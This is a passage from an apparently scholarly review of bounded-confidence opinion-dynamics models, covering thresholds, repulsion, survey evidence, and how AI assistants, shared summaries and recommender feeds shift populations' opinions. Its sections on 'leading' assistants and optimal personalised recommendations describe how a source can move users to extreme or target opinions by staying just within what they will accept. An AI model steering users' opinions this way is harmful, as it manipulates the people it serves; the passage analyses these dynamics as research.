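| 0.25 | 625, random | 1 | 1.8 |

The rule is least useful near consensus, where researchers have measured the threshold directly. Blondel and colleagues found that a large population stays in one group until the scale is about 5.1 times as long as ε, so the threshold is about ε = 0.2. They proved consensus only above about 0.26, by following evenly spaced opinions through two updates by hand. The threshold also depends on who can hear whom. Starnini and colleagues report that it rises to 0.5 in large networks where the average number of contacts stays fixed as the population grows.

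The published consensus threshold for the Deffuant-Weisbuch model is ε = 0.5, which makes the model look much less favourable to agreement. Ben-Naim and colleagues' calculations explain most of the difference. Just below 0.5, two tiny groups break off at the ends of the scale, each with less than half a percent of the population. Almost everyone else still agrees until ε falls to about 0.27, where the central group splits in two. At about 0.22, a new and initially very small group appears in the centre. So whether the outcome at ε = 0.4 counts as consensus depends on whether a fringe of a few people in a thousand matters.

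### When one person can reunite two groups

The six neighbours split at ε = 0.24, although a large population would reach consensus at that value. They reach consensus only when ε is at least 0.35. Small populations split more easily because they often have nobody with a middle opinion to connect the others.

Suppose a seventh neighbour arrives with an opinion of 0.5 after the other six have settled at 0.313 and 0.687. She is 0.187 from both groups, so each hears her and she hears both. The groups move to 0.360 and 0.640, then to 0.395 and 0.605. They are now 0.21 apart, close enough to hear each other, and the third update brings all seven to 0.5.

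Blondel and colleagues call a final state stable if one added person of very small weight can change it only slightly. They proved that two groups of sizes $W_A$ and $W_B$ form a stable pair exactly when the distance $d$ between them satisfies

$$d > \left(1 + \frac{\min(W_A, W_B)}{\max(W_A, W_B)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

or, for groups of equal size, when $d$ is at least 2ε. The newcomer can do most damage by standing at the average of all the group members' opinions. If both groups are within ε of that point, she stays near it and draws them together, however little weight she has. If one is further away, she loses contact with it and joins the other. The six neighbours' groups are 0.374 apart, less than the 0.48 that stability requires. For a group of 80 and a group of 20, 1.25ε is the dividing line, because the average is close to the larger group and out of the smaller one's reach.

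Separate groups can take a long time to merge. Suppose ε is 0.5 and one person stands at 0.5 between 50 people at 0.05 and 50 at 0.95. Each update moves both groups about 2% of their remaining distance towards her, and everyone agrees after 31 updates. With 500 people on each side, agreement takes 296 updates. After 20 updates, the groups would look permanently polarised.

The researchers conjecture that large populations with smoothly spread opinions almost always reach a stable state, because a few people remain between any two groups that form too close together. In one of their simulations, 501 people settled into two groups that violated the condition. When they simulated 5,001 people drawn from the same distribution, two groups formed again, but the few people between them eventually pulled the groups together. Polarisation in a small simulation may therefore be a poor guide to how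 a whole society would behave.

### Why averaging cannot go beyond the starting extremes

These models can divide a population, but they cannot take anyone past the most extreme opinion present at the start. Let $M$ be the highest opinion at time $t$. Every new opinion is an average of old ones, none of which is above $M$, so

$$x_i(t+1) \le M \quad \text{for everyone.}$$

The same argument applies to the lowest opinion, and repeating it at every step shows that no opinion ever leaves the starting range. This holds for the DeGroot, Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant-Weisbuch models because all three update opinions only by averaging. If everyone starts between 0.3 and 0.7, no one can reach 0.9, whatever the value of ε.

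People at the edges usually become more moderate. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the person with the highest opinion value moves down as soon as she hears anyone with a lower one. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) concludes that bounded-confidence models cannot drive a population to the extremes unless the modeller inserts extreme people. The six neighbours, for example, started on average 0.3 from the neutral point and ended in two camps only 0.187 from it.

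The proof limits only the range of opinions, so people can still move away from 0.5 within that range, as C and D both did. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, even the average can move outwards. For example, three people at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 with ε = 0.24 start with an average of 0.667 and all end at 0.672. This happens because the person at 0.7 influences both of the others, who do not influence each other at first. The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule doesn't allow this, since a meeting never increases the two people's average distance from 0.5. Such shifts are a weak basis for explaining radicalisation.

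### Unequal bounds, noise and repulsion

Hegselmann and Krause found a stronger exception. They let people on the left listen further to the left than to the right, and people on the right do the reverse, while keeping the total width of attention the same. With a total width of 0.6, the population still reached consensus under a mild bias but split under a stronger one, and the camps moved further apart as the bias grew. At the maximum bias, a person at 1 listens only to opinions above her own. There are none, so she never moves, but she still attracts people below her. Opinions then gather near 0 and 1. The population becomes more extreme without repulsion or an outside source, although some people must still start at the ends.

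If everyone has the same bias to one side, the population drifts that way. For example, if everyone takes into account opinions farther to their right than to their left, even a consensus forms to the right of centre.

People can also differ in how open-minded they are, and making some of them less open-minded can bring the whole group to agreement. Six evenly spaced neighbours with ε = 0.32 split into two groups, and with ε = 0.15 they never move at all. But suppose C and D have a bound of 0.15 and the other four have 0.32. C and D initially stay put, which gives the others time to move towards them. A and B then get close enough to hear D, and E and F get close enough to hear C, so these four meet at 0.5. By then they are close enough for C and D to hear them, and all six agree after seven updates.

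Whether people influence each other on one issue can also depend on their opinions on other issues. Tan and Cheong simulated 200 people with opinions on two issues and ε = 0.1. When people listened only to those close to them on both issues, one run ended in 16 groups. When closeness on either issue was enough, the run ended in a single group. A model with only one opinion scale leaves out this effect, in which two people who disagree about rent caps may keep talking because they agree about schools.

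Groups are less permanent when people give a little weight to distant opinions or sometimes change their own at random. Suppose people always give some weight to everyone, however distant, and this shrinks the range of opinions by 0.1% per round. DeGroot's argument then guarantees eventual consensus, but halving the range could take almost 700 rounds, so the split may outlast the people in practice. Starnini and colleagues describe other models in which people occasionally pick a new opinion at random. Opinions then never settle completely, and a random pick can fall outside the starting range.

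Repulsion removes the limit on the range of opinions. *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities* (Kann and Feng, 2023) gives some pairs of people a hostile tie, which pushes their opinions apart while they are within ε of each other. With ε = 0.24, two such opinions at 0.45 and 0.55 move to 0.38 and 0.62 in one update, exactly ε apart. In larger networks, final opinions could span a much wider range than the initial ones, and they fragmented more than in the standard model. In other models, repulsion starts only when two people's opinions are far apart, and modellers usually have to add a boundary to stop opinions from moving outwards forever.

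An extreme source that never changes its position can also pull people outwards. The proof still holds if we count the source as a member of the population, so people can move as far as the source's position but no further.

### What the original analysis missed

In 2002 Hegselmann and Krause described an orderly progression in which many groups become two, and then one, as ε grows. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) says that this was wrong. For a given starting population, the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", and in the most dramatic cases a consensus breaks down when a larger ε makes people more open-minded. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, had already found that after a fall in ε turns consensus into polarisation, a further fall can restore consensus for a range of lower values.

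Hegselmann's new method uses the fact that, in every case he analysed, the outcome changes at only finitely many values of ε. For the six neighbours, the only such values between 0.2 and 0.35 are about 0.219, 0.25 and 0.3.

| ε | Final opinions | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to just under 0.219 | 0.334 and 0.666 | 0.33 |
| 0.219 to just under 0.25 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.3 | 0.289 and 0.711 | 0.42 |
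| 0.3 to just under 0.35 | 0.264 and 0.736 | 0.47 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |

As everyone becomes more open-minded, the two groups end up further apart, until they suddenly merge. A wider bound lets A and F reach C and D sooner, before the two halves have moved closer together. Making everyone slightly more willing to listen could therefore increase polarisation, at least in a group this small.

The list also shows why Hegselmann insists on exact fractions instead of ordinary computer arithmetic. At ε = 0.25, the third update depends on whether A at 0.15 can hear C at 0.4. The difference is exactly 0.25, so she can. But a rounding error in the last decimal place could make the computed difference slightly larger, and the groups would then end at 0.313 and 0.687 instead of 0.289 and 0.711. In a large simulation, errors like this can change the number of groups. Published thresholds therefore describe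 typical behaviour more reliably than they predict what a particular population will do.

### Do people stop listening at a distance?

The models predict different responses to a distant opinion. In DeGroot's model, an opinion twice as far from a person's own shifts it twice as much. In a bounded-confidence model, the shift also grows with distance, but it drops to zero at the confidence bound, ε. In a model with repulsion, a distant opinion shifts the person's own further away.

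The experiments that Starnini and colleagues review give mixed evidence for a confidence bound. In one, by Chacoma and Zanette, people most often kept their opinion, sometimes compromised, and less often adopted the other person's. The difference in confidence between the two people predicted their choice, while the distance between their opinions seemed to matter very little, which counts against a bound. An experiment on wealth redistribution by Balietti and colleagues supports one, because people's opinions converged more when they felt close to the other participant, though feeling close to someone isn't the same as holding a similar opinion.

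The evidence for repulsion is weaker still. Takács and colleagues showed people opinions at various distances from their own and found that people tended to move towards those opinions. Neither distance nor dislike of the source reliably pushed them away. A follow-up found weak signs of repulsion when strong disagreement was combined with ideological difference. The lack of firm evidence matters because repulsion is one of the simplest ways to produce extremisation in the models.

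Population surveys don't match the basic bounded-confidence models' prediction that opinions collapse onto a few exact values and stay there. According to Starnini and colleagues, the overall distribution of answers in the European Social Survey changes little from year to year, although panel surveys show individuals changing their answers often. On political questions, the distribution often has five peaks: one in the centre, one at each end, and one between the centre and each end. Unlike the basic models, models with noise can keep a distribution stable while individuals change their opinions.

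Online data show more clearly whom people choose to engage with. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) studied replies in a Reddit forum on US politics, replies on Twitter about COVID-19, and Twitter follows among people discussing contentious topics such as abortion and gun control. They estimated users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts or fact-checks of the links they shared. They then measured the range of opinions among the people each user replied to or followed.

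They compared these ranges with those in networks where they had shuffled the ties at random but kept each person's number of contacts. The real ranges were narrower, by about 0.6 standard deviations in both reply networks. Users' own opinions were also closer to their contacts' than in the shuffled networks, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Both patterns were stronger in the follow networks. Many users' ranges also extended further to one side of their own opinion, typically towards the mainstream view around them. This is the opposite of the bias that produced extreme camps in Hegselmann and Krause's simulations.

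These ranges are not estimates of ε, because the study recorded who interacted with whom but did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. People can reply to a post to attack it, or follow someone they already agree with without being influenced. A gradual decline in interest with distance would also produce narrow ranges, so the results do not show a sharp cut-off. People may also have come to resemble their contacts after they connected.

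To estimate the confidence bound directly, researchers would have to assign people to sources whose opinions differ from theirs by different amounts, and measure people's opinions privately before and after. The chatbot experiments come close, because some of the chatbots changed people's minds by arguing against views they already held. A narrow confidence bound predicts little or no change there. But these participants had agreed to a conversation, while users of Reddit and Twitter can ignore anyone. The confidence bound may therefore be a better description of whom people choose to listen to than of how they respond once they are listening.

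## An assistant inside a bounded-confidence population

The six neighbours who disagreed about rent caps ended up in two groups of three, at 0.313 and 0.687, because nobody listened to opinions more than 0.24 away from her own. Suppose all six start asking an AI assistant about rent caps. The outcome depends on where its answers fall on the scale and whether each neighbour finds them close enough to her own view to take seriously.

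### Four assistants and two groups

This example is constructed for this text and does not come from a published model. At each update, a person averages the opinions within 0.24 of her own, as before. If the assistant's answer is also within 0.24, it makes up a tenth of her new opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = 0.9\,\bar{x}_i(t) + 0.1\,a_i(t).$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of the people she hears, including herself, and $a_i$ is the answer she gets. If the answer is further away, she ignores it and moves to $\bar{x}_i$. The members of each group already agree, so only the assistant can move anyone until the two groups can hear each other.

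A pooled assistant learns from all six people together and gives everyone the average of their opinions, 0.5. Both groups are 0.187 away from that, close enough to listen, and each update closes a tenth of the distance. After five updates, the gap between the groups has shrunk from 0.374 to 0.221, and they are close enough to listen to each other again. The sixth update brings all six people to 0.5.

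A mirroring assistant gives each user her own opinion back, so no one's opinion changes and the population stays split. The model has no variable for how sure people are, so it leaves out the confidence that people gained from confirming examples in Batista and Griffiths's experiment.

A leading assistant takes a position on the same side of 0.5 as the user but 50% further from it, stopping at 0 or 1 if that would take it off the scale. A user at 0.687 gets an answer of 0.780, which is close enough to influence her, and she moves to 0.696. Each update increases her distance from 0.5 by 5%, so the next answer is further out too, and the two groups move towards opposite ends of the scale.

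An overshooting assistant gives an answer three times as far from 0.5 as its user's opinion, again capped at the end of the scale. The user at 0.687 gets an answer of 1, which is 0.313 away from her opinion, so she ignores it, and so does everyone else.

| Updates | Pooled | Mirroring | Leading | Overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.313 and 0.687 |
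| 5 | 0.390 and 0.610 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.261 and 0.739 | 0.313 and 0.687 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.249 and 0.751 | 0.313 and 0.687 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.164 and 0.836 | 0.313 and 0.687 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.046 and 0.954 | 0.313 and 0.687 |

The confidence bound limits how far a source can move someone in one step, but not how far it can move her in total. The leading assistant moves fairly moderate people almost to the ends of the scale without ever giving an answer they would reject. The proof that averaging can't move people past the starting extremes doesn't apply here, because the assistant keeps adding an opinion more extreme than anyone's.

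### How far ahead an assistant can stand

The figure of 50% is arbitrary, but the example works for a range of values. If an assistant stands $m$ times as far from 0.5 as its user, the distance between them is greatest at the moment its answer reaches the end of the scale, when it equals $\tfrac12(1 - 1/m)$. Users therefore listen all the way if

$$m \le \frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This allows any multiple up to about 1.92 with ε = 0.24, and up to 1.25 with ε = 0.1. An assistant can still lead narrow-minded people to the ends of the scale, but only in smaller steps.

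Trusting the assistant less only slows the process down. If its answers had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the groups would need 116 updates instead of 12 to get two-thirds of the way from the centre to the ends.

Abstaining doesn't help much either. If only one of the three people in each group used the leading assistant, both groups would still move outwards, by a little under 2% per update instead of 5%, because the other two would keep averaging their opinions with hers. The three would stay close together, so a study comparing users with non-users would miss most of the drift.

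The leading assistant pushes people away from 0.5, even when they all agree with each other. If all six people started at 0.52, they would move towards 1 together and end in consensus at the extreme. They would end up polarised only if they started on both sides of 0.5.

The pooled assistant's success depends more on the starting point. It could reunite the six neighbours because their groups were only about 1.6ε apart. In large populations, groups are usually about 2.2ε apart, so an assistant midway between two equal groups is 1.1ε from each, just too far to influence either.

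Unequal groups are easier to reunite, because the average lies closer to the larger one. Suppose the groups are 2.2ε apart and one has 60% of the people. The average is 0.88ε from the larger group, which is close enough for that group to listen to the assistant and start moving. After seven updates the smaller group can hear the assistant too, and after twelve the groups can hear each other. Because the majority listened first, it moves further, and the groups meet 1.21ε from where the majority began and 0.99ε from where the minority began.

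### One source for everyone

Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated 500 people with a pooled assistant, or "oracle", that told everyone the average of the population's previous opinions. People started with random opinions between 0 and 1, had a confidence bound ε between 0.02 and 0.16, and gave the oracle's answer a weight between 1% and 32%. When they always listened to the oracle, opinions converged on a single value however small the weight. When they ignored answers farther than ε from their own opinion, separate groups usually persisted.

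Rodrigo used simulation, but the proof of consensus in DeGroot's model also works for this result when people always listen, because the oracle's answer has the same weight in everyone's new opinion. If that weight is 1%, each update shrinks the range of opinions by at least 1%, so a range of 1 falls below 0.01 after at most 459 updates, whatever the value of ε.

The argument holds even if the answer isn't an average. A source that always answered 0.9 would also produce a consensus, at 0.9. People agree because they all hear the same answer, so a consensus created by a shared assistant is no evidence that the assistant represents its users fairly.

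When people do apply the bound, the oracle's answer is usually near the middle of the scale, so it influences only the central groups. In some runs everyone still converged on one opinion, mainly when ε was large and the oracle's weight was small. Rodrigo suggests that a weak pull changes opinions slowly enough for more people to join the larger groups.

The same thing happened when some people had independent evidence of the true answer, which was 0.8. If they gave that evidence a lot of weight, they moved towards 0.8 so quickly that they left the others behind. An oracle that everyone listened to kept the population together and, with enough weight, brought everyone to the true answer even when only 5% had evidence. If everyone had evidence, however, the oracle could delay them, because it repeated the population's own average and so diluted the influence of the evidence.

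People's final accuracy was about the same whether the oracle averaged everyone's opinions or only those of people with evidence. This is discouraging for developers who hope to fix a shared assistant by training it on experts, although in this model experts and everyone else also talk to one another.

*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) simulates a population that uses a language model whose opinion never changes, so there is no feedback from people to the model. Some people never use the model, some rely on it completely and adopt its opinion, and some treat it as one source among others, considering its opinion only if it is within their confidence bound. The simulation also includes stubbornness, differences in authority and random events.

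The team ran 7,986 combinations of settings 100 times each. The average shift in opinion depended on the language model's position and had no significant relationship with ε or the mix of users. The spread of opinions did depend on the mix. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.267 when nobody used the language model and 0.370 when everyone relied on it partly. It was 0 when everyone relied on it completely, which follows from the rule for those users.

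Li and colleagues present the higher figure as a benefit because they value diversity of opinion. A less welcome explanation is that a source with a fixed opinion draws in people whose views are already close enough for it to influence them and leaves the rest behind, which also increases the spread. In the simulation, people who rely completely on the language model also still talk to others, so they pass its opinion on to people who never use it, an effect that a survey of users would miss.

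### When opposing groups repel each other

In the models so far, people ignore distant opinions. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (Araújo, 2026) examines what a shared summary does when people move away from distant opinions instead. They still move towards nearby opinions, and they ignore those at a middle distance. They divide their attention between one another and a summary of the whole discussion, such as an AI-written digest of a long comment thread.

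Take two equal groups on either side of the centre, each at distance $y$ from it. They are far enough apart to repel each other, but both are close enough to a summary at the centre for it to attract them. If people give the summary a share $\lambda$ of their attention and repulsion has strength $\eta$, the distance changes at the rate

$$\dot{y} = \left[(1-\lambda)\,\eta - \lambda\right] y.$$

The first term is the push from the other group, and the second is the pull of the summary. The groups come together if $\lambda$ exceeds $\eta/(1+\eta)$. With $\eta = 0.4$, the summary needs just under 29% of people's attention. Araújo proves this threshold, but the proof applies only while the groups repel each other and the summary attracts both. The results for what happens after they leave those zones come from simulation.

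The summary works because it hides how far apart the groups are. Its average is correct, so an audit that checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

If the summary gets the average wrong, the whole population can drift. Suppose 60% of people are at 0.7 and 40% are at 0.3, but the summary reports a split of 70 to 30. Its average is then 0.58 instead of 0.54. As long as everyone still finds the summary attractive, the population's average rises, but the distance between the groups changes as it would with an accurate summary, so a measure of polarisation would not detect the error.

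Random errors also matter more when everyone gets the same summary. Suppose answers are typically off by 0.1 and people give them a weight of 0.1. One shared error moves the whole population by about 0.01. If 10,000 people each get an answer with an independent error, most of the errors cancel, and the average opinion moves by only about 0.0001. Personalisation therefore reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a bias shared by all the answers.

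### Two sources that balance each other

A population can leave the middle even when people are offered two opposed sources. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, added two fixed media outlets, at equal distances on either side of the centre, to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, in which people meet in pairs. In one step out of ten, the person whose turn it is consults an outlet instead of another person. She prefers the outlet on her own side. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone at 0.6 picks that outlet 73% of the time. She then moves halfway towards the outlet she picked, however far away it is.

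If ε is large enough for the population to form one main group, that group stays in the centre as long as the outlets are no further out than 0.3 and 0.7. With more extreme outlets, the group drifts to one side. If it happens to lean slightly right, it consults the right-hand outlet more, which moves it further right.

On the scale from −1 to 1 that Zheng and Porter use, a group at $x$ with outlets at $M$ and $-M$ moves at a speed proportional to

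$$M \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{5x}{2}\right) - x.$$

Near the centre, the first term is about $5Mx/2$. It outweighs the second if $M$ is above 0.4, which means one outlet is below 0.3 and the other above 0.7 on the scale from 0 to 1. With outlets at 0.25 and 0.75, the group settles at about 0.32 or 0.68, depending on which way it first leaned.

The proof of the threshold uses a simplified equation that treats the group as a single point, and simulations of the full model gave about the same value. In one long simulation, a second large group appeared on the opposite side after the first had stopped drifting. The 5 in the equation is how strongly people prefer the outlet on their own side, and Zheng and Porter kept it fixed. A smaller number raises the threshold, and at 2 or below no outlet on the scale is extreme enough to cause drift. Törnberg and colleagues found a similar threshold when users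 chose between assistants, although in that case the assistants moved instead of the users.

### Feeds that choose whom people hear

A recommender can influence opinions without adding one of its own, by changing who hears whom. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, made one change to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. Instead of meeting at random, people mostly meet others with similar opinions. The chance that person $i$ meets person $j$ is proportional to

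$$|x_i - x_j|^{-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, every pair of people is equally likely to meet. At $\gamma = 1$, a person is five times as likely to meet someone 0.1 away as someone 0.5 away, and at $\gamma = 1.6$, about 13 times as likely.

In simulations with 500 people and ε = 0.32, random meetings led to consensus, but at $\gamma = 1.6$ the population usually split into two groups. With ε = 0.2, where random meetings already gave two groups, stronger selection pushed the number of groups towards three. Similar people merge into tight groups before they have met many people with in-between opinions, who would have connected the groups.

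The effect on speed was larger. With ε = 0.4, the number of meetings per person before opinions settled grew roughly as $35\,e^{\gamma^{3.4}}$, from 35 at $\gamma = 0$ to about 95 at $\gamma = 1$ and about 4,900 at $\gamma = 1.6$. The slowdown was similar with ε = 1, where everyone is willing to listen to everyone. The population always reached consensus eventually, but many groups coexisted for a long time first. So a feed can keep people's opinions apart for as long as anyone is likely to observe them, even if nobody is closed-minded.

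Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, show how much the results depend on when the simulation stops. They ran the same model with 250 people and allowed 100,000 rounds, whereas the original study had allowed up to ten million. When $\gamma$ was 1.6 or more, tens of groups remained at the end, with more in networks where each person had only a few contacts. But people disagreed less than they had at the start, because the average distance between two people's opinions was at most about 0.17, half of what it is when opinions are spread evenly.

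Selection can also develop from people's own experience. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (Thompsky, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair of connected people a tie strength between 0 and 1, and pairs with stronger ties meet more often. A meeting strengthens the tie if the two compromise and weakens it if their opinions are too far apart for them to influence each other. The model describes people's habits, but a feed that learned whose posts a user had agreed with would follow a similar rule.

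The paper proves that ties within each final group approach 1 and ties between groups approach 0. People still listen to anyone within ε when they meet, so this doesn't mean that adaptive ties create the groups. But the weak ties between groups would make a split harder to undo. If each failed meeting halves a tie, ten of them reduce it to about a thousandth of its original strength, so people who later became more open-minded would still rarely meet anyone from the other group. In simulations with small ε, adaptive ties made opinions settle faster in dense networks and more slowly in sparse ones.

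On social media, people can also change whom they follow. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) simulated 500 users who each followed about 15 others and saw ten recommended posts at a time. They compared two kinds of feed, one recommending posts with opinions close to the user's own and the other recommending posts by people who shared many contacts with the user. Users moved towards posts within their confidence bound, and sometimes dropped an account they disagreed with and followed someone whose recommended post they liked.

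When people changed their opinions and their follow lists at similar rates, recommending similar opinions tended to separate the network before opinions across the population split. Users ended up following mostly like-minded accounts. Measuring only opinions at that stage would have shown little polarisation, although the conditions for it were already in place.

Populations whose network had separated first still almost always reached consensus without reposting, but a sizeable share ended up polarised when reposting was allowed. The researchers argue that recommending similar opinions delays polarisation but makes it worse in the end. Their evidence for this is mixed. In populations that reached consensus, such recommendations reduced polarisation along the way. When the network separated first, the final number of closed triangles of followers, their measure of echo chambers, was only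 7% higher than with recommendations based on shared contacts. Nearly all of these results come from simulations with a single confidence bound.

### Steering one crowd or many individuals

Unlike these feeds, the campaigner in *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) tries to bring as many people as possible into a target range of opinions by a set date. The campaigner states one public opinion per round, which need not be sincere. With bounded confidence, finding the best sequence of statements was extremely difficult, even for ten rounds and very few people. Tests suggested that genetic algorithms, which improve random guesses by trial and error, would almost never find a good campaign.

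When every message goes to both groups of neighbours, a campaign's success depends on the order of its messages as well as their content. Suppose a campaigner wants everyone above 0.7. The group at 0.313 hears nothing above 0.553, but a message at 0.553 pulls the group at 0.687 down. The campaigner can avoid this by first moving the upper group close to 1 with messages too high for the lower group to hear, then raising the lower group with messages too low for the upper group to hear.

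An assistant that answers each person separately can lead both groups upwards at once by giving each user an opinion exactly 0.24 above their own until the target is within reach. With a weight of 0.1, this is the fastest way to lead the upper group towards 1, and it brings that group to 0.95 in 18 updates. The leading assistant takes 24 updates to do the same, although it has no target and does no planning.

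Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, prove similar results for a model in which influence fades smoothly with distance instead of stopping at a bound. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and the recommender wants everyone at 1. Each person's next opinion is

$$x_i(t+1) = a \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-a)\,u_i\,e^{-s(u_i - x_i(t))^2},$$

where $u_i$ is the recommendation she gets, $a$ is the weight she gives to the people around her and $s$ is how quickly she loses interest in distant recommendations.

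They first gave everyone the same recommendation at every step. With $s = 4$, a recommendation of 0.5 brings everyone to 0.5 from any starting point. When the recommendation is above about 0.78, there are two possible outcomes. With a recommendation of 0.9, people who all start at the same opinion end at 0.9 if that opinion is above roughly 0.55, and at about 0.05 if it is below. A population that starts at a neutral 0.5 therefore ends much further from 0.9 with a recommendation of 0.9 than with a recommendation of 0.5.

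Part of this backfire comes from how the formula treats rejection. When someone rejects a recommendation, the last term falls to zero, which is also the neutral opinion, so the rejection pulls them towards neutral. The overshooting assistant's users, by contrast, stay where they are. The finding that bold messages can move people backwards depends on this treatment of rejection, but the finding that they reach fewer people does not.

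Next they fitted the recommendation to each person. The best choice is

$$u_i = \tfrac12\left(x_i + \sqrt{x_i^2 + 2/s}\,\right),$$

or 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

With $s = 4$, someone at 0 gets a recommendation of 0.35 and someone at 0.5 gets one of 0.68. Only people at 0.875 or above get the target itself as their recommendation. The paper proves that these recommendations bring everyone to the target from any starting point, and that no other sequence gets people closer to it in the same time.

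The last part is less impressive than it sounds for people who start on the opposite side. Someone at −1 gets a recommendation of 0.11, which she almost entirely rejects, and much of her shift comes from the formula's pull towards neutral. For people who start at neutral or beyond, the rule works much like the leading assistant, keeping its recommendations slightly ahead of their opinions.

The recommender needs each person's current opinion and a measure of how receptive people are, which the model assumes is the same for everyone. If receptiveness is uncertain, the recommender can use the lowest plausible value. Grünter and colleagues prove that people then still reach the target, but more slowly. In a simulation where the recommender used too high a value, it recommended opinions too far from people's current ones, and they never reached the target.

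### Conditions and outcomes

The proofs mostly cover simple sources and simple populations, while the results on feeds that select for similarity come almost entirely from simulation. In the table, distances and bounds are on a scale from 0 to 1, and "calculated" marks results that follow directly from the rules of the constructed example.

| Whom people listen to | What the source learns from | Size of ε | Outcome | Basis |
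|---|---|---|---|---|
| People within ε, and a shared source always | Everyone's average | Any | Consensus | Proved by the range argument; also simulated by Rodrigo |
| People and a shared source, both only within ε | Everyone's average | 0.02 to 0.16 | Groups usually persist | Simulated by Rodrigo |
| The same, with two equal groups | Everyone's average | At least half the gap between the groups | The groups merge | Calculated |
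| People within ε, and an assistant that mirrors each user | Each user's opinion | 0.24 | The split stays | Calculated |
| People within ε, and an assistant 50% further out than each user | Each user's opinion | At least 0.167 | Extremisation, in one group or two | Calculated |
| People within ε, and an assistant three times as far out as each user | Each user's opinion | 0.24 | The two groups ignore it and stay put | Calculated |
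| People and a fixed source, both only within ε | Nothing | Many values | Wider spread than without the source | Simulated by Li and colleagues |
| People within ε, and two opposed fixed outlets always | Nothing | Large enough for one main group | The group drifts to one side if the outlets are beyond 0.3 and 0.7 | Proved for a simplified equation and simulated by Zheng and Porter |
| A shared summary that attracts, and an opposing group that repels | Everyone's opinions | Summary within reach, other group far outside it | The groups approach if the summary gets enough attention | Proved by Araújo while those distances hold |
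| Mostly similar people | Users' current opinions | 0.2 to about 0.35 | More groups | Simulated by Sîrbu and colleagues |
| Mostly similar people | Users' current opinions | 1, so no effective bound | Consensus, but extremely slowly | Simulated by Sîrbu and colleagues |
| Mostly people with whom they compromised before | Past meetings | Any | Ties between the final groups fade to nothing | Proved by Thompsky and colleagues |
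| Accounts they follow and posts with similar opinions | Recent posts | 0.225 | The network tends to separate before opinions do | Simulated by Zhao and colleagues |
| People around them, and a recommendation fitted to each person | Each user's opinion | No sharp bound | Everyone reaches the recommender's target | Proved by Grünter and colleagues |

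## Models in which the assistant and its users both learn

Most sources in the previous section's models either held a fixed position or immediately copied their users' current opinions. A real assistant instead changes when its developer retrains it, so it lags behind its users while still influencing them. When both sides change, the outcome depends on which changes faster and on the assistant's objective.

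### One user and one assistant

Take the woman who asks about rent caps, with opinion $x$, and an assistant whose answers sit at $m$ on the same scale. In each round she moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the assistant, and retraining moves the assistant a fraction $b$ of the way towards her:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,(m_t - x_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + b\,(x_t - m_t).$$

This example is constructed, not taken from a published model. It makes the assistant's task easier by letting it see the user's opinion directly instead of having to guess it from clicks.

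The gap between the two shrinks by the factor $1-a-b$ every round, so they end at the same point. The sum $b\,x + a\,m$ never changes, because her step adds to it exactly what the assistant's step takes away. Together these facts fix the meeting point:

$$x_\infty = m_\infty = \frac{b\,x_0 + a\,m_0}{a+b}.$$

Suppose a user starts at 0.3, the assistant starts at 0.5, and her learning rate $a$ is 0.02. An assistant that never learns ($b=0$) eventually brings her to 0.5. If it learns as slowly as she does ($b=0.02$), they meet at 0.4. If it learns ten times as fast ($b=0.2$), she ends at about 0.318. An assistant that learns faster moves her less because it reaches her position before she has moved far.

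Fast learning preserves differences between people only if they have separate assistants. If each user has a personal assistant that starts at 0.5, users keep a share $b/(a+b)$ of their original differences, which is 91% with the fast learner and 50% with the slow one. If everyone shares one assistant that learns from their average, they all end at the same opinion however fast it learns, as with Rodrigo's oracle. Faster learning keeps that shared opinion closer to the users' original average.

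### An assistant that tracks who the user used to be

People also change for reasons of their own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, add a third pull to the same loop. Circumstances favour some set of values $E$, and experience moves the user towards it at a rate $w$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,(m_t - x_t) + w\,(E_t - x_t).$$

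The assistant still moves a fraction $b$ of the way towards the user, so its picture of her is an average of her past values. If $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$, she ends up trailing it by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{b}\right).$$

Without an assistant she would trail by $v/w$. At the paper's default settings ($a = b = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$, $v = 0.002$), the assistant doubles this lag from 0.04 to 0.08. Lowering $b$ to 0.02 raises it to 0.24. The assistant pulls her back toward a slightly out-of-date version of herself, and the faster it learns, the more recent that version is.

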